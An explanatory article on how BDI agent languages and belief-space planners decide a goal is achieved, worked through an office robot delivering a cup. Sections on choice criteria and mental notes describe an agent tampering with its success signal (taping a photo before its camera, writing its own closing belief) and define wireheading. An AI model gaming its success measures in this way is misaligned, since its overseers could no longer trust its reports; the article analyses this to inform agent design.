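# Goals Checked Against Beliefs Instead of the World in BDI Agents and Belief-Space Planners

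## What does it mean to check a goal against beliefs?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it has to achieve, and which course of action it has settled on. The names come from folk psychology. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces them from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents, through a formal logic of belief and intention, to the programming frameworks that now use beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. Such a program "believes" something only in the sense that its store of facts contains or implies it.

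A program needs that store because it cannot sense everything at once. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, illustrate this with OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS received wind readings only from some aircraft, at certain places and times. No single reading covered the whole wind field, so the system had to store what it gathered and revise it after each new reading. In their scheme, desires hold the objectives, and intentions hold the course of action the system has currently chosen, so it doesn't have to replan from scratch whenever the wind shifts. The agent draws its courses of action from a library of plans that a programmer writes beforehand. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which the agent may use it, and the steps to take.

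*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes planning as a search through predicted states. The planner begins with a starting state, a goal formula (the condition to bring about) and a description of every available action, which lists what must hold before the action and what will hold after it. It tries sequences of actions against these descriptions until it finds one whose predicted final state satisfies the formula. A separate acting procedure then carries out the sequence and observes what happens. *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* calls deciding what to achieve "deliberation" and deciding how to achieve it "means-ends reasoning". A planner does only means-ends reasoning, while a BDI agent does both but usually picks a plan from its library instead of building one.

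### The cup and the desk

Someone tells an office robot to put a cup on the desk. The world state is how things actually are in the office. At the start, the cup is in the kitchen, whether or not the robot has a record of that. The robot's image software turns each camera picture into percepts, which are facts such as "there is a cup on the desk". A belief update then changes the belief base, the store of facts that the robot currently takes to be true. The relevant entry is on(cup, desk). The order becomes an achievement goal, a goal to bring about a condition, which programmers write as !on(cup, desk) in the BDI language AgentSpeak.

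The belief base in Rao and Georgeff's working system stored only simple facts about the present. These facts could not contain "or" or "if", so a robot using the system could not record that the cup is either on the desk or in the sink. A planner that works under uncertainty instead keeps a belief state, which is either the set of all world states that are possible given its information or a probability distribution over them. Such a planner can represent both locations and, if it uses probabilities, can assign, for example, a 70 per cent chance to the cup being on the desk.

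An agent's beliefs can be wrong. Rao and Georgeff chose the word "belief" over "knowledge" because beliefs give only the likely state of the environment, and assumptions about sensor accuracy sometimes fail in practice. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) likewise defines beliefs as "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" information.

The entry on(cup, desk) can get into the belief base without any picture of the desk. A colleague may send it to the robot in a message, or the robot may add it after acting. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, defines every basic action in their language GOAL as an update of the agent's beliefs. If the update for "put the cup on the desk" adds on(cup, desk), the robot will believe the cup is on the desk even when it has slipped out of the gripper.

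### Four combinations

A robot checks an achievement goal against its beliefs if it drops the goal once it believes the condition holds. If the goal is for a cup to be on the desk, the robot keeps the goal until it believes the cup is there and then drops it, whether or not the cup is actually there.

| | Robot believes on(cup, desk) | Robot does not believe on(cup, desk) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cup is on the desk** | Stops, rightly | Keeps working for nothing |
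| **Cup is not on the desk** | Stops too soon: false success | Keeps working, rightly |

What the robot does depends on the column alone. The row settles whether it was the right thing to do.

The robot behaves as expected when its beliefs match the world. If the cup is in the kitchen and the belief base has no entry placing it on the desk, the robot picks a plan or gets one from its planner, fetches the cup and sets it on the desk. If the cup is on the desk and the belief base has that entry, the robot drops the goal and turns to other work. If the entry was there before the order came, a GOAL agent does not adopt the goal at all, because the language forbids adopting a goal that the agent already believes achieved.

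The robot does needless work if, for example, a colleague carries the cup to the desk while the robot is charging. The robot still sets off for the kitchen. It may pass the desk, see the cup and stop, or it may find the kitchen shelf empty and bring a second cup from somewhere else. It may also give up. Rao and Georgeff's interpreter ends each cycle by dropping the goals that have succeeded and then those that have become impossible, so a robot that can find no cup to carry might drop its goal as impossible even though the goal already holds.

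An agent can fail a check against its beliefs simply because it lacks information. In *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues designed an intermediate language into which programmers could translate several BDI languages. It has one rule for an agent that believes the condition and another for an agent that does not. The second rule applies both to a robot that believes the cup is somewhere else, such as the kitchen, and to a robot that has no idea where the cup is.

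In a false success, the agent closes a goal as met although the condition does not hold in the world. The robot may mistake a pen-holder for a cup, or someone may have taken the cup away since the robot last looked. This error is harder to recover from than needless work, because a robot that is still working keeps moving and looking, and has a fair chance of detecting the cup. After the robot stops, it may still take pictures, and a later one may lead it to remove on(cup, desk) from its belief base. But it has already dropped the goal, so the change in belief does not make it resume the task. Dennis and colleagues describe a separate type, the maintain goal, which triggers a plan when the agent stops believing the condition, but an order to put a cup on a desk would not normally create one.

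### Why the test reads something internal

The robot can check the desk only by updating its beliefs about it. When it points its camera at the desk, it receives another percept and updates its beliefs again. It could also look from three angles, weigh the desk, or ask the person who gave the order, but the results would still be data in memory, which is all that the code deciding whether to stop can read. De Boer and colleagues make this point about GOAL, where an agent's beliefs are all the information it has for deciding whether to drop a goal.

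A designer could remove the belief base and wire a pressure switch under the desktop directly to the robot's motors. That robot would store no facts, so in one sense it would test the desk itself. But it would still be responding to the switch, which a paperback can press as well as a cup can. The path from the cup to the decision is shorter, but errors can still occur along it.

Some formal work removes the difference between belief and world by assumption. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on agents that pursue many goals, supposes for simplicity that the agent fully observes its environment, so its beliefs about the current state must match the world. Ghallab and colleagues give an acting loop that observes the current state *s* and returns success if *s* satisfies the goal formula *g*. In a running robot, *s* is whatever the sensors and software have delivered,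 though on paper it looks like the actual state of the world. Their book lists incorrect information among the reasons a plan that would be certain to work under a perfect model can fail.

The scheduling agent in OASIS kept to a landing sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. This stopping rule depended on the agent's beliefs, but the goal was still for the aircraft to land.

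### Goal content, stopping test and choice criterion

The phrase "the robot's goal" can refer to three things, which can differ from one another. The **goal content** is what the goal is about, here the cup being on the desk. The **stopping test** is the check that makes the robot treat the goal as met and stop pursuing it. The **choice criterion** is the predicted quantity the robot uses to rank its possible actions.

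A goal's content is easy to confuse with its stopping test because the same formula serves as both. GOAL uses the same logical language for beliefs and goals, so the test is whether the belief base implies the formula in the goal base. Dennis and colleagues define goals as states of the world that the agent is trying to bring about, and they also require the agent to believe an achievement goal holds before removing it. These statements are compatible because the definition describes the goal's content and the requirement is its stopping test.

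In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann describes a philosophical dispute over the same distinction in human desire. Bertrand Russell held that the content of a desire is whatever ends the restless behaviour. A hungry animal searches until it finds food, so food is what it desires. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, then on this view he had wanted the punch. Baumann separates what fulfils a desire from what satisfies it, and either can happen without the other. Annie may get the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or a cheese sandwich may content her although she wanted ham.

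The robot's equivalent of the punch is a reboot that wipes its list of goals. A reboot ends the fetching just as a cup on the desk does, but nobody ordered a reboot. The content of a goal therefore fits the standard view of desire that Farokhi Kakesh (2023) defends in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, on which a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* obtains. ("Satisfied" here means what Baumann means by "fulfilled".) The argument carries over to machines, except that Wittgenstein thought a desire specifies its own content, whereas on(cup, desk) is about cups because programmers and users take it that way. Anyone who ignores their intentions and infers the robot's goal from its behaviour alone will find only the stopping test.

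The choice criterion does its work earlier, while the robot is still comparing options. Suppose there are two. The robot can carry the cup over, which works nine times in ten, or it can tape a photograph of a cup on a desk in front of its own camera. Suppose also that the image software reports a cup that is there 95 per cent of the time, reports one that is not there 5 per cent of the time, and falls for the photograph 98 per cent of the time. If the robot carries the cup, the probability that the cup ends up on the desk is 0.90, and the probability that the robot ends up believing so is

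0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If the robot tapes up the photograph, the probability that the cup will be in the right place is 0, but the robot will believe with probability 0.98 that it is there. A robot that ranks actions by where the cup will be carries the cup, while one that ranks them by what it will believe tapes up the photograph. Both robots have the same order from their owners and the same stopping test.

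*General agents contain world models* uses a criterion about the world, since its optimal agent follows whichever policy makes achieving the goal most probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes two theories of human desire that differ in a similar way. On the most widely held theory, to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring about *p*. Beliefs guide the action, but its aim is *p* itself. A rival theory holds that to desire *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p*. An agent that acted for the sake of that pleasure would have a reason to use the photograph, because *p* would only need to seem true.

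A faulty stopping test causes mistakes. If a photograph happens to hang in front of the camera, the robot stops too soon. But a robot that chooses actions by their predicted effects on the world has no reason to hang one there, because it predicts that the cup would stay in the kitchen. A better camera makes the mistake rarer. A faulty choice criterion gives the robot a reason to tamper, which means changing the process that measures success instead of bringing about what the process is meant to measure. (Wireheading is tampering in which an agent secures its own signal of success directly.) A better camera rules out this photograph, but the robot still ranks the remaining tricks by how well they would work.

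Many BDI agents have no choice criterion in this sense. They take a plan that fits the goal and whose conditions hold according to the belief base. If several plans qualify, the default in Dennis and colleagues' language is to take the top one. A robot run by such an agent tapes up a photograph only if a programmer put that into the plan library. A planner searches through combinations of actions that nobody wrote down, so the criterion matters much more for a planner.

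The cup example leaves several questions open. What does an agent language require before a goal is dropped, and does a probabilistic planner require certainty or something less? Under what conditions does the robot's belief that the cup is there guarantee that it is? Some instructions are about belief from the start. If the robot has to find out whether the cup is on the desk, may it settle the question by moving the cup? And would a planner that predicts the robot's future beliefs still choose to tape up the photograph, given that the robot will remember doing so?

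## When does an AgentSpeak agent count a goal as achieved?

Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak, a small logical language based on the BDI systems of the time, in *AgentSpeak(L)* (1996). He wrote that an agent with the achievement goal !g wants to reach a state where g is "a true belief". Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge leave belief out of their definition in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, where the agent wants a state of the world in which g is true. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues use the same wording in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011).

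These definitions set different conditions for achieving the goal. Under the later one, a cup on the desk is enough. Rao's phrase has two readings. It may require a belief that is also true, in which case the cup must be on the desk and the robot must have registered it. Or "true" may mean only that g follows from the belief base, in which case a robot fooled by a photograph of a cup has achieved its goal. The weaker reading fits the language better, since an AgentSpeak interpreter can evaluate g only against the belief base.

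The AgentSpeak interpreter closes an achievement goal g when the plan it chose for g finishes, regardless of what the belief base contains by then. Believing g does not by itself make the agent stop pursuing it, although either definition could suggest that it does.

### From an order to a stack of plans

An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs and a plan library. Programmers write each plan as `trigger : context <- body`, where the context lists what the agent must believe before it may use the plan, and the body can contain further goals and changes to the belief base as well as actions. A robot that tidies an office might have these two plans:

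```
+!tidy : true
   <- !on(cup,desk); !wiped(shelf).

+!on(cup,desk) : in(cup,kitchen)
   <- go(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(desk); release(cup).
```

The plus sign in a trigger means that the agent has gained a goal or a belief, so +!tidy is the event of gaining the goal !tidy, and +on(cup,desk), without the exclamation mark, would be the event of gaining the belief on(cup,desk).

Suppose the owner sends the robot the goal !tidy. According to Vieira and colleagues, the interpreter repeats a cycle for as long as the agent runs. In each cycle, it takes in at most one message, handles at most one event and carries out one step of one intention.

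The owner's message adds +!tidy to a set of waiting events. When the interpreter selects that event, it collects the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches. It then keeps only the applicable plans, which are those whose context follows from the belief base. A selection function, which the programmer can rewrite, picks one applicable plan, and the interpreter starts an intention with a copy of it. An intention is a stack of unfinished plans, and only the top one runs.

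The tidying plan begins with the goal !on(cup,desk). The interpreter suspends the intention and raises the event +!on(cup,desk). Since the robot believes in(cup,kitchen), the fetching plan is applicable, and the interpreter puts it on top of the tidying plan:

```
top:    +!on(cup,desk) : in(cup,kitchen)
           <- go(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(desk); release(cup).

below:  +!tidy : true
           <- !on(cup,desk); !wiped(shelf).
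```

The goal !on(cup,desk) stays at the front of the tidying plan while the robot works on it. The interpreter deletes each action from the fetching plan as the robot carries it out, so that plan's body is empty after release(cup).

### What happens when the plan runs out

Rao's Definition 16 covers this moment. It applies when the top plan has the trigger +!g(t) and an empty body, and the plan beneath it has the form

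e : b ← !g(s); h₂; …; hₙ.

If some substitution θ of values for variables makes g(t) and g(s) identical, the interpreter discards the top plan, deletes !g(s), and leaves

(e : b ← h₂; …; hₙ)θ.

The substitution returns any values determined while the plan ran, such as which of several desks the robot used. The definition doesn't require g to be in the belief base, so in the example, the robot moves on to wiping the shelf as soon as it has opened its gripper.

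Vieira and colleagues keep this rule, again requiring only that the goal match the trigger of the finished plan. They attach no belief check to !g, though their notation could easily express one, since they use one for test goals. A test goal, written ?g, queries the belief base and succeeds at once only if some substitution makes g follow from it.

A programmer could even write

```
+!on(cup,desk) : true <- true.
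```

where `true` as a body means that there is nothing to do. An agent that selects this plan closes the goal without moving. The plan is useless for a robot, but it is legal, and the interpreter records the outcome as an achievement like any other.

Jason, a Java interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, follows the same rule. Its release notes (Jason, 2024) list the possible states of a goal and explain "finished" as meaning that the goal has been achieved, for example because a plan for !g has finished. This fits the formal definition in Bordini and Hübner's *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, under which an agent intends g exactly when +!g is the trigger of some plan in one of its running or suspended intentions. Under this definition, the agent no longer intends g once the plan has left the stack.

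Under the original AgentSpeak rules, a goal !g can close without the agent ever believing g, as when the plan ends without any percept of the desk. The goal can also stay open after the agent comes to believe g. If a colleague puts a cup on the desk while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, and the robot sees it, the belief base gains on(cup,desk) but the fetching plan continues. Textbook-style summaries often describe the agent as done with !g once it adds the belief g, which is wrong for goals that run under these rules.

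People probably keep repeating the summary because well-written programs behave as if it were true. In Rao's example, a robot clears waste from a road. Its plan for reaching a location moves it one lane and then posts the same goal again. This repeats until the robot believes it is at the location, when a plan with an empty body applies. Rao's program includes this belief check, but AgentSpeak does not require it.

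### Making the goal depend on belief

Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge call AgentSpeak's goals "normally procedural" in their poster *Plan Patterns for Declarative Goals in AgentSpeak*. A procedural goal counts as achieved when the plan called for it finishes, much as a procedure in a program returns when it reaches its last line. A declarative goal names a condition and counts as achieved only when the agent believes that condition holds.

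They did not want to change the language to get declarative goals. In the longer paper, Hübner and colleagues argue that a programmer sometimes needs to run a plan simply as a procedure, so the interpreter should not force a belief check on every goal. For goals that do name a condition, they give a pattern, a recipe for rewriting ordinary plans. Applied to the cup, it produces this program:

```
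+!on(cup,desk) : on(cup,desk) <- true.

+!on(cup,desk) : in(cup,kitchen)
   <- go(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(desk); release(cup);
      ?on(cup,desk).

+on(cup,desk) : true <- .dropGoal(on(cup,desk), true).
```

The plan `+!on(cup,desk) : on(cup,desk) <- true` handles the case where the robot already believes the cup is on the desk. Its context is the goal condition and its body is empty, so the goal succeeds immediately. This works only if the selection function tries plans in the order they appear in the program. Otherwise, the robot could choose the plan for fetching the cup even though it believes the cup is already there.

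The fetching plan is the old one with the test goal ?on(cup,desk) added at the end. If the belief base contains on(cup,desk) when the robot reaches the test, the test succeeds, the plan body is empty and the goal closes by the ordinary rule. If it doesn't, the interpreter first raises the event +?on(cup,desk), according to the Jason FAQ, in case the programmer has written a plan to handle it. Such a plan might turn the camera towards the desk or send a query to another agent. If no plan applies, the test fails and so does the fetching plan.

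Because of this second chance, the test in the pattern can succeed without a matching belief. The rule that removes a goal when its plan finishes also applies to test goals, so the plan `+?on(cup,desk) : true <- true` would answer the test without any belief about the cup. A programmer could cause the same problem by accident, with a plan that points the camera at the desk and ends without checking what the camera found.

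If the belief arrives while the robot is still working, it triggers the plan that begins with `+on(cup,desk)`, whose action `.dropGoal(on(cup,desk), true)` ends the goal with success. Bordini and Hübner later gave the exact rule. The interpreter searches all intentions for a plan that is waiting on the goal, deletes the goal from that plan, and discards everything stacked above that plan. If the robot spots a cup on the desk while halfway to the kitchen, it discards the fetching plan and starts on the shelf.

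This closing plan responds to the event of adding a belief, and because the interpreter handles only one event per cycle, the belief may be gone by the time the plan runs. Suppose the camera mistakenly reports a cup in one picture and the next picture corrects the error. The robot removes on(cup,desk) from its belief base, but the event +on(cup,desk) may still be in the queue. When the interpreter reaches that event, the context `true` always holds, so the goal closes although the robot no longer believes the cup is there. Writing `+on(cup,desk) : on(cup,desk)` instead would make the interpreter check the belief base before it closes the goal.

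Programmers who look for `.dropGoal` in the current Jason library won't find it under that name. Bordini and Hübner already split it into two actions, `.succeed_goal(g)` for `.dropGoal(g, true)` and `.fail_goal(g)` for `.dropGoal(g, false)`, and the present documentation keeps both. According to Jason's *Class fail_goal*, the latter aborts g as if a plan for it had failed and raises the event -!g. Williams, in *Goal-based programming*, a set of lecture slides from Liverpool, teaches the pattern with the new name:

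```
+g : true <- .succeed_goal(g).
```

Whether a goal counts as a success depends entirely on which trigger the programmer puts in front of the action that closes it. Hübner and colleagues also close goals as successes when the reason for pursuing them has gone, as when a robot is fetching a beer that its owner no longer wants. In their program for a museum robot, nothing adds the belief "patrol" to the belief base, so the night-time goal !patrol stays open until the robot perceives the dawn, and then closes as a success.

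A more recent extension builds the test into the plan. Ricci, Bordini and colleagues (2018), in *AgentSpeak(ER)*, let the programmer write a goal condition after the symbol `<:`, and the agent counts the goal as achieved when that condition is met:

```
+!on(cup,desk) : in(cup,kitchen) <: on(cup,desk) {
   <- go(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(desk); release(cup).
}
```

If the programmer leaves the condition out, the goal counts as achieved when all the actions in the main sequence are complete, which keeps old programs working. If a plan has no main sequence and consists only of reactions to events, the default condition is false, because otherwise the goal would count as achieved immediately. According to Jason's *Releases*, version 3.0 added this extension to the interpreter. Jason programmers can now write declarative goals directly, though goals are still procedural by default.

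### A slipped cup and a misread picture

Suppose the cup slides out of the gripper in the corridor and the robot does not register it. The robot drives to the desk and opens an empty gripper. If the goal is procedural, the robot then counts it as achieved, even though its belief base has no entry that places the cup on the desk. The success is false, but it does not rest on a false belief, because the robot never checked for such an entry.

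Under the declarative version, the camera shows an empty desk, so the belief base has no entry on(cup,desk) and the final test fails. The interpreter then raises the goal-failure event -!on(cup,desk). In the basic pattern, the robot gives up at this point. Hübner and colleagues offer a variant that adds the plan `-!on(cup,desk) : true <- !on(cup,desk)`, which makes the robot try again. Trying again only helps if a suitable plan exists. The cup is now in the corridor, and if the robot still believes in(cup,kitchen), it will drive past the cup to an empty kitchen shelf.

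An agent with a procedural goal may also be able to detect the slip. Under Bordini and Hübner's rules for Jason, the interpreter suspends an intention during each action until it receives a report of success or failure. If the action fails, its plan fails too. A gripper with a pressure sensor could therefore reveal the slip before the robot reaches the desk. But Hübner and colleagues assume only that the hardware reports whether it executed the requested action, and an empty gripper can still open as commanded and report success.

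A misread camera image can instead favor the procedural robot. Suppose each robot mistakes a pen-holder on the desk for a cup as it sets out. The declarative robot gains the belief on(cup,desk), which triggers the closing plan, and the cup stays in the kitchen. The procedural robot gains the same false belief but still fetches the cup, because the plan it is running never refers to that belief.

| What goes wrong | Procedural goal | Declarative goal |
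|---|---|---|
| Cup slips, no failure report, camera shows an empty desk | Closes, wrongly | Fails the final test |
| Cup slips, gripper reports a failure | Plan fails | Plan fails |
| Grip holds, camera reports a cup before the robot has fetched it | Fetches the cup, closes rightly | Closes early, wrongly |
| Grip holds, camera misses the cup on the desk | Closes, rightly | Fails the final test |
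| Cup slips, no failure report, camera reports a cup anyway | Closes, wrongly | Closes, wrongly |

How much the declarative version gains depends on when the robot looks. As before, the robot delivers the cup nine times in ten, and its camera misses a cup 5 per cent of the time and reports one that isn't there equally often. If failed deliveries go unreported, the procedural robot closes the goal every time and is wrong in 10 per cent of runs. If the same robot has a final test on a single picture, without the closing plan, it closes the goal wrongly in only 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of runs, but it treats a successful delivery as a failure in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent.

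The closing plan makes the robot much more likely to stop too soon, because one false report at any time is enough to trigger it. If the robot takes ten pictures of the desk before it reaches the kitchen, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real cameras tend to repeat a mistake in the same scene, so the true figure would usually be lower. The plan does save the robot a needless trip when a colleague has brought the cup, but a programmer who cares more about delivering the cup than saving a trip might leave it out and rely on the final test.

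### What can add the closing belief

Under the declarative pattern, an agent counts a goal as achieved when its belief base contains the goal, rather than when a plan finishes. Sensors are only one of the things that can change the belief base.

Percepts enter through the belief update, which is part of the agent's wider architecture rather than the AgentSpeak rules. The update can add or remove beliefs, and it raises an event for each change. Hübner and colleagues mention a condition that is removed from the belief base because the agent did not perceive it in a given cycle.

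The agent's own plans can write beliefs too. The formula +b in a plan body adds b to the belief base as a mental note, and the FAQ of Jason confirms that it also raises the event +b. A programmer might therefore end the fetching plan like this:

```
... release(cup); +on(cup,desk); ?on(cup,desk).
```

The test now succeeds every time the robot reaches it, and the closing plan would fire in any case, so the goal behaves procedurally even though it looks declarative. If the cup slipped, this is worse than a plain procedural goal, because the robot would wrongly close the goal either way but now also has a false belief that other plans may rely on.

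Such a note can be reasonable. A robot without a camera has no better way to track where it left things, and the language GOAL treats every action as an update to the agent's beliefs. Mental notes can also be based on sensor readings. In the museum program of Hübner and colleagues, the plan `+battery_level(B) : B = 1.0 <- +battery_charged` responds to a full battery reading by adding the belief that marks the charging goal as achieved, so the note is as reliable as the battery sensor.

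A premature note is a programming error as long as the selection function simply takes the top applicable plan. It becomes more than that if the function compares plans by results. Vieira and colleagues point out that a Jason programmer can label plans with an expected payoff or chance of success and choose between them on that basis. If the programmer estimates the chance of success from how often each plan has closed its goal, a plan that writes its own closing belief will score higher than one that waits for the camera. (An agent that works out for itself that it could alter its sensors is a separate problem, which belongs with planners.)

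Messages are a third source of beliefs. In the rules of Vieira and colleagues, an agent that receives a "tell" message with the content on(cup,desk) adds that belief and raises the event. They define "tell" as the sender, s, intending the receiver to believe "(that s believes)" the sentence. The rule adds the sentence itself and records the sender as its source, whereas a more cautious receiver would record only that the sender believes it. A plan or test that doesn't specify a source matches it like any other belief, so a message from another agent can make the goal count as achieved while the robot is still in the kitchen.

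The designer can restrict this with a function that decides, for each message, whether to accept it from that sender, and the interpreter discards any message the function rejects. But a trusted sender's information can still be out of date. For example, a colleague who is usually right about cups may have last looked at the desk an hour ago.

In Jason, a "signal" message can end the goal without any belief. According to Jason's release notes, this message type, new in version 2.4, adds an event to the receiver's queue without changing its belief base. If another agent signals `on(cup,desk)`, the robot gets the event `+on(cup,desk)`, and the closing plan, whose context is `true`, ends the goal. The stricter context `on(cup,desk)` prevents this too. Agents can also send each other plans. If the robot accepted `+?on(cup,desk) : true <- true` into its plan library from a trusted source, it would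 from then on pass its own final test whenever the belief was missing.

Finally, a belief can follow from others. Jason allows inference rules in the belief base, in the style of the logic programming language Prolog:

```
on(X,desk) :- on(X,tray) & on(tray,desk).
```

A robot that believes the cup is on the tray and the tray is on the desk will then pass the test ?on(cup,desk), although its belief base has no entry for that fact. The inference would not trigger the closing plan, because events come from additions to the belief base and an inferred fact is never added. The robot would therefore carry on until the final test. Rules can also be wrong or go out of date. A rule that was sound when the tray had a rim may fail with a flat tray. Since version 2.0 a plan can add rules while the agent runs, so a single step in a plan body can change what counts as the cup being on the desk. Bordini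 and Hübner listed such rules among the features that still lacked a formal semantics.

### Tests that accept only percepts

Vieira and colleagues designed a way for agents to take the origin of a belief into account by annotating each belief with its sources. In Jason, source(percept) marks something the agent perceived, source(self) marks a mental note, and an annotation with the sender's name, such as source(ann), marks something another agent told it. One belief can have several sources. If Ann says that the cup is on the desk and the agent then sees it there through its camera, the entry becomes on(cup,desk)[source(ann), source(percept)].

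A query that lists sources succeeds if some stored belief matches its content and has all of those sources, even if the belief also has others. In the paper's example, a plan for rescuing a drowning person requires the agent itself to have seen the person. The belief drowning(man)[percept, passerby] satisfies the plan's context, but a belief that came only from the passer-by would not. A query that lists no sources accepts a belief from any source, so a message or a mental note can lead the agent to count an ordinary declarative goal as achieved.

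To make the cup goal depend on perception, the programmer has to restrict every place where the belief can close it:

```
+!on(cup,desk) : on(cup,desk)[source(percept)] <- true.

+!on(cup,desk) : in(cup,kitchen)
   <- go(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(desk); release(cup);
      ?on(cup,desk)[source(percept)].

+on(cup,desk)[source(percept)] : on(cup,desk)[source(percept)]
   <- .succeed_goal(on(cup,desk)).
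```

If the programmer changed only the final test, a message from Ann would still trigger the closing plan and the robot would never reach the test. With all three changes, her message does not close the goal, and neither does a signal or a note the robot wrote after opening its gripper. The robot can still use what Ann told it, for instance by looking at the desk before driving to the kitchen.

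The restriction also excludes some good evidence. The museum robot's belief battery_charged has the source "self" because a plan added it, so a charging goal that accepted only percepts would never count as achieved, even with a full battery. The programmer would have to test the sensor's report, battery_level(1.0)[source(percept)], instead. The published rules do not specify which sources an inferred belief inherits from its premises, so it is unclear whether such a belief would meet the restriction.

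The restricted test can still succeed without evidence from a sensor. A plan for +?on(cup,desk) that names no source is still relevant to the test, just as a query that names no source matches any belief, so the empty plan described earlier is still a risk. An annotation can also be wrong about where a belief came from. In Williams's version of the pattern for maintenance goals, where the agent has to keep a condition true, the program starts with the line g[source(percept)]. He explains it as setting g from a sensor value, but the belief comes from the program text, so until the first real percepts arrive, the agent holds a belief labelled as perceived that no sensor has delivered.

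The label records which channel a belief came through, not whether the channel worked. If the vision system misidentifies a pen-holder as a cup, the agent records on(cup,desk)[source(percept)], and a photograph of a cup taped in front of the lens can produce the same entry. Accepting only percepts removes errors that come from other agents' messages or from beliefs the agent added itself without checking. It doesn't remove the 5 per cent of false reports in the calculation above, because those were all percepts.

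A programmer can require a belief to have more than one source. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a plan that acts on an accusation of cheating only if two named witnesses support it. The corresponding test for the cup would be `?on(cup,desk)[source(percept), source(ann)]`, which requires both the camera and Ann as sources. This helps if Ann looked for herself. But the annotations in Vieira and colleagues' rules do not nest, so the robot cannot tell where Ann got her information. If the robot's camera misread the desk, the robot told Ann there was a cup, and Ann repeated this to the robot, the belief would carry both sources and pass the test, even though both reports came from the same camera error.

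## How do other agent languages and theories of intention end a goal?

An AgentSpeak programmer decides whether an agent must hold a supporting belief before a goal ends. The theories of intention that shaped the BDI languages don't allow that choice, because they define commitment by what an agent must believe before it may drop a goal. Several languages later built a version of that definition into their interpreters.

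### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), wanted to make explicit "the conditions under which an agent can drop his goals". Their main building block is the persistent goal, which they define for an agent x and a condition p:

```
P-GOAL(x, p)  =  GOAL(x, LATER p)
                 ∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
                 ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),  ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
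```

GOAL(x, LATER p) means that the agent has chosen a future in which p is false now and true later. BEL(x, ¬p) means that the agent believes p is false now. In the last clause, BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever comes about, A comes about first, and □¬p means that p will never hold. So before the agent drops the goal, it must come to believe either that p holds or that p never will.

In the part of the formula that governs giving up a goal, p appears only inside beliefs and goals. So if a colleague puts the cup on the desk while the robot is in the corridor, the robot still has to keep its goal, but it may drop the goal if the camera mistakes a pen-holder for the cup.

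The BEFORE clause permits the agent to stop, but a different part of the theory requires it to. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, point out that in Cohen and Levesque's theory, whatever an agent believes holds in every future it has chosen. Once the robot believes that the cup is on the desk, all its chosen futures begin with the cup there. But LATER p is true only in futures that begin without the cup there. The theory does not allow an agent's goals to contradict each other, so the robot must drop the goal at once, whether or not its belief is true.

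### Three degrees of commitment

Rao and Georgeff objected to that assumption, since it makes an agent adopt as a goal anything it considers inevitable, such as the next sunrise. In their own logic, time branches. A condition is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch from the present moment and "optional" if it holds on at least one. With ◇φ for "φ holds at some point", their axiom of blind commitment is

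INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) ).

The symbol ⊃ means "implies" and U means "until". An agent that intends φ to come about on every branch will, whatever happens, keep that intention until it believes φ. This "until" is a weak one, which also allows the agent to keep the intention for ever. The other two kinds of commitment differ only in what follows the U:

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until |
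|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

If the only cup breaks, a blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver it. A single-minded robot may stop, because it no longer believes any possible future leads to a cup on the desk. An open-minded robot may also stop when the delivery is still possible but no longer among its goals, for instance if the owner has gone home.

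Rao and Georgeff liken a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true to Cohen and Levesque's "fanatically committed" agent, but the two may give up in different circumstances. Suppose the robot learns that someone may have thrown the cup away. It no longer believes that it can deliver the cup, but it doesn't believe that it can't. A single-minded agent can then stop, while Cohen and Levesque's agent, which has a persistent goal, must continue until it believes the goal can't be achieved.

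From the blind axiom, Rao and Georgeff prove that the agent will inevitably come to believe φ. The proof also needs an axiom that every intention ends at some point, which bars an agent from putting things off indefinitely. Since a blindly committed agent can end its intention only after believing φ, it must eventually believe φ. Single-minded and open-minded agents also come to believe φ if they go on regarding it as an option or a goal until then.

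The theorem establishes only a belief in φ. To derive φ itself, they add an axiom of true beliefs, BEL(φ) ⊃ φ, and call an agent that satisfies it "competent". They concede that real agents will often fall short of this axiom because it also covers beliefs about the future, but note that true beliefs about the present would be enough.

They also admit that the proof never uses the axiom that links intending an action to doing it. A robot that parks in the corridor until its camera falsely reports a cup therefore satisfies the theorem as well as one that makes the delivery. The logic also rules out a blindly committed robot with a perfect camera in a building without cups, because its intention would have to end but could not. Another theorem assumes that the agent performs only intended actions and, while acting, keeps its beliefs about what those actions will lead to. These assumptions connect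 the belief to the agent's own actions, but concluding that the belief is true still requires the axiom of true beliefs.

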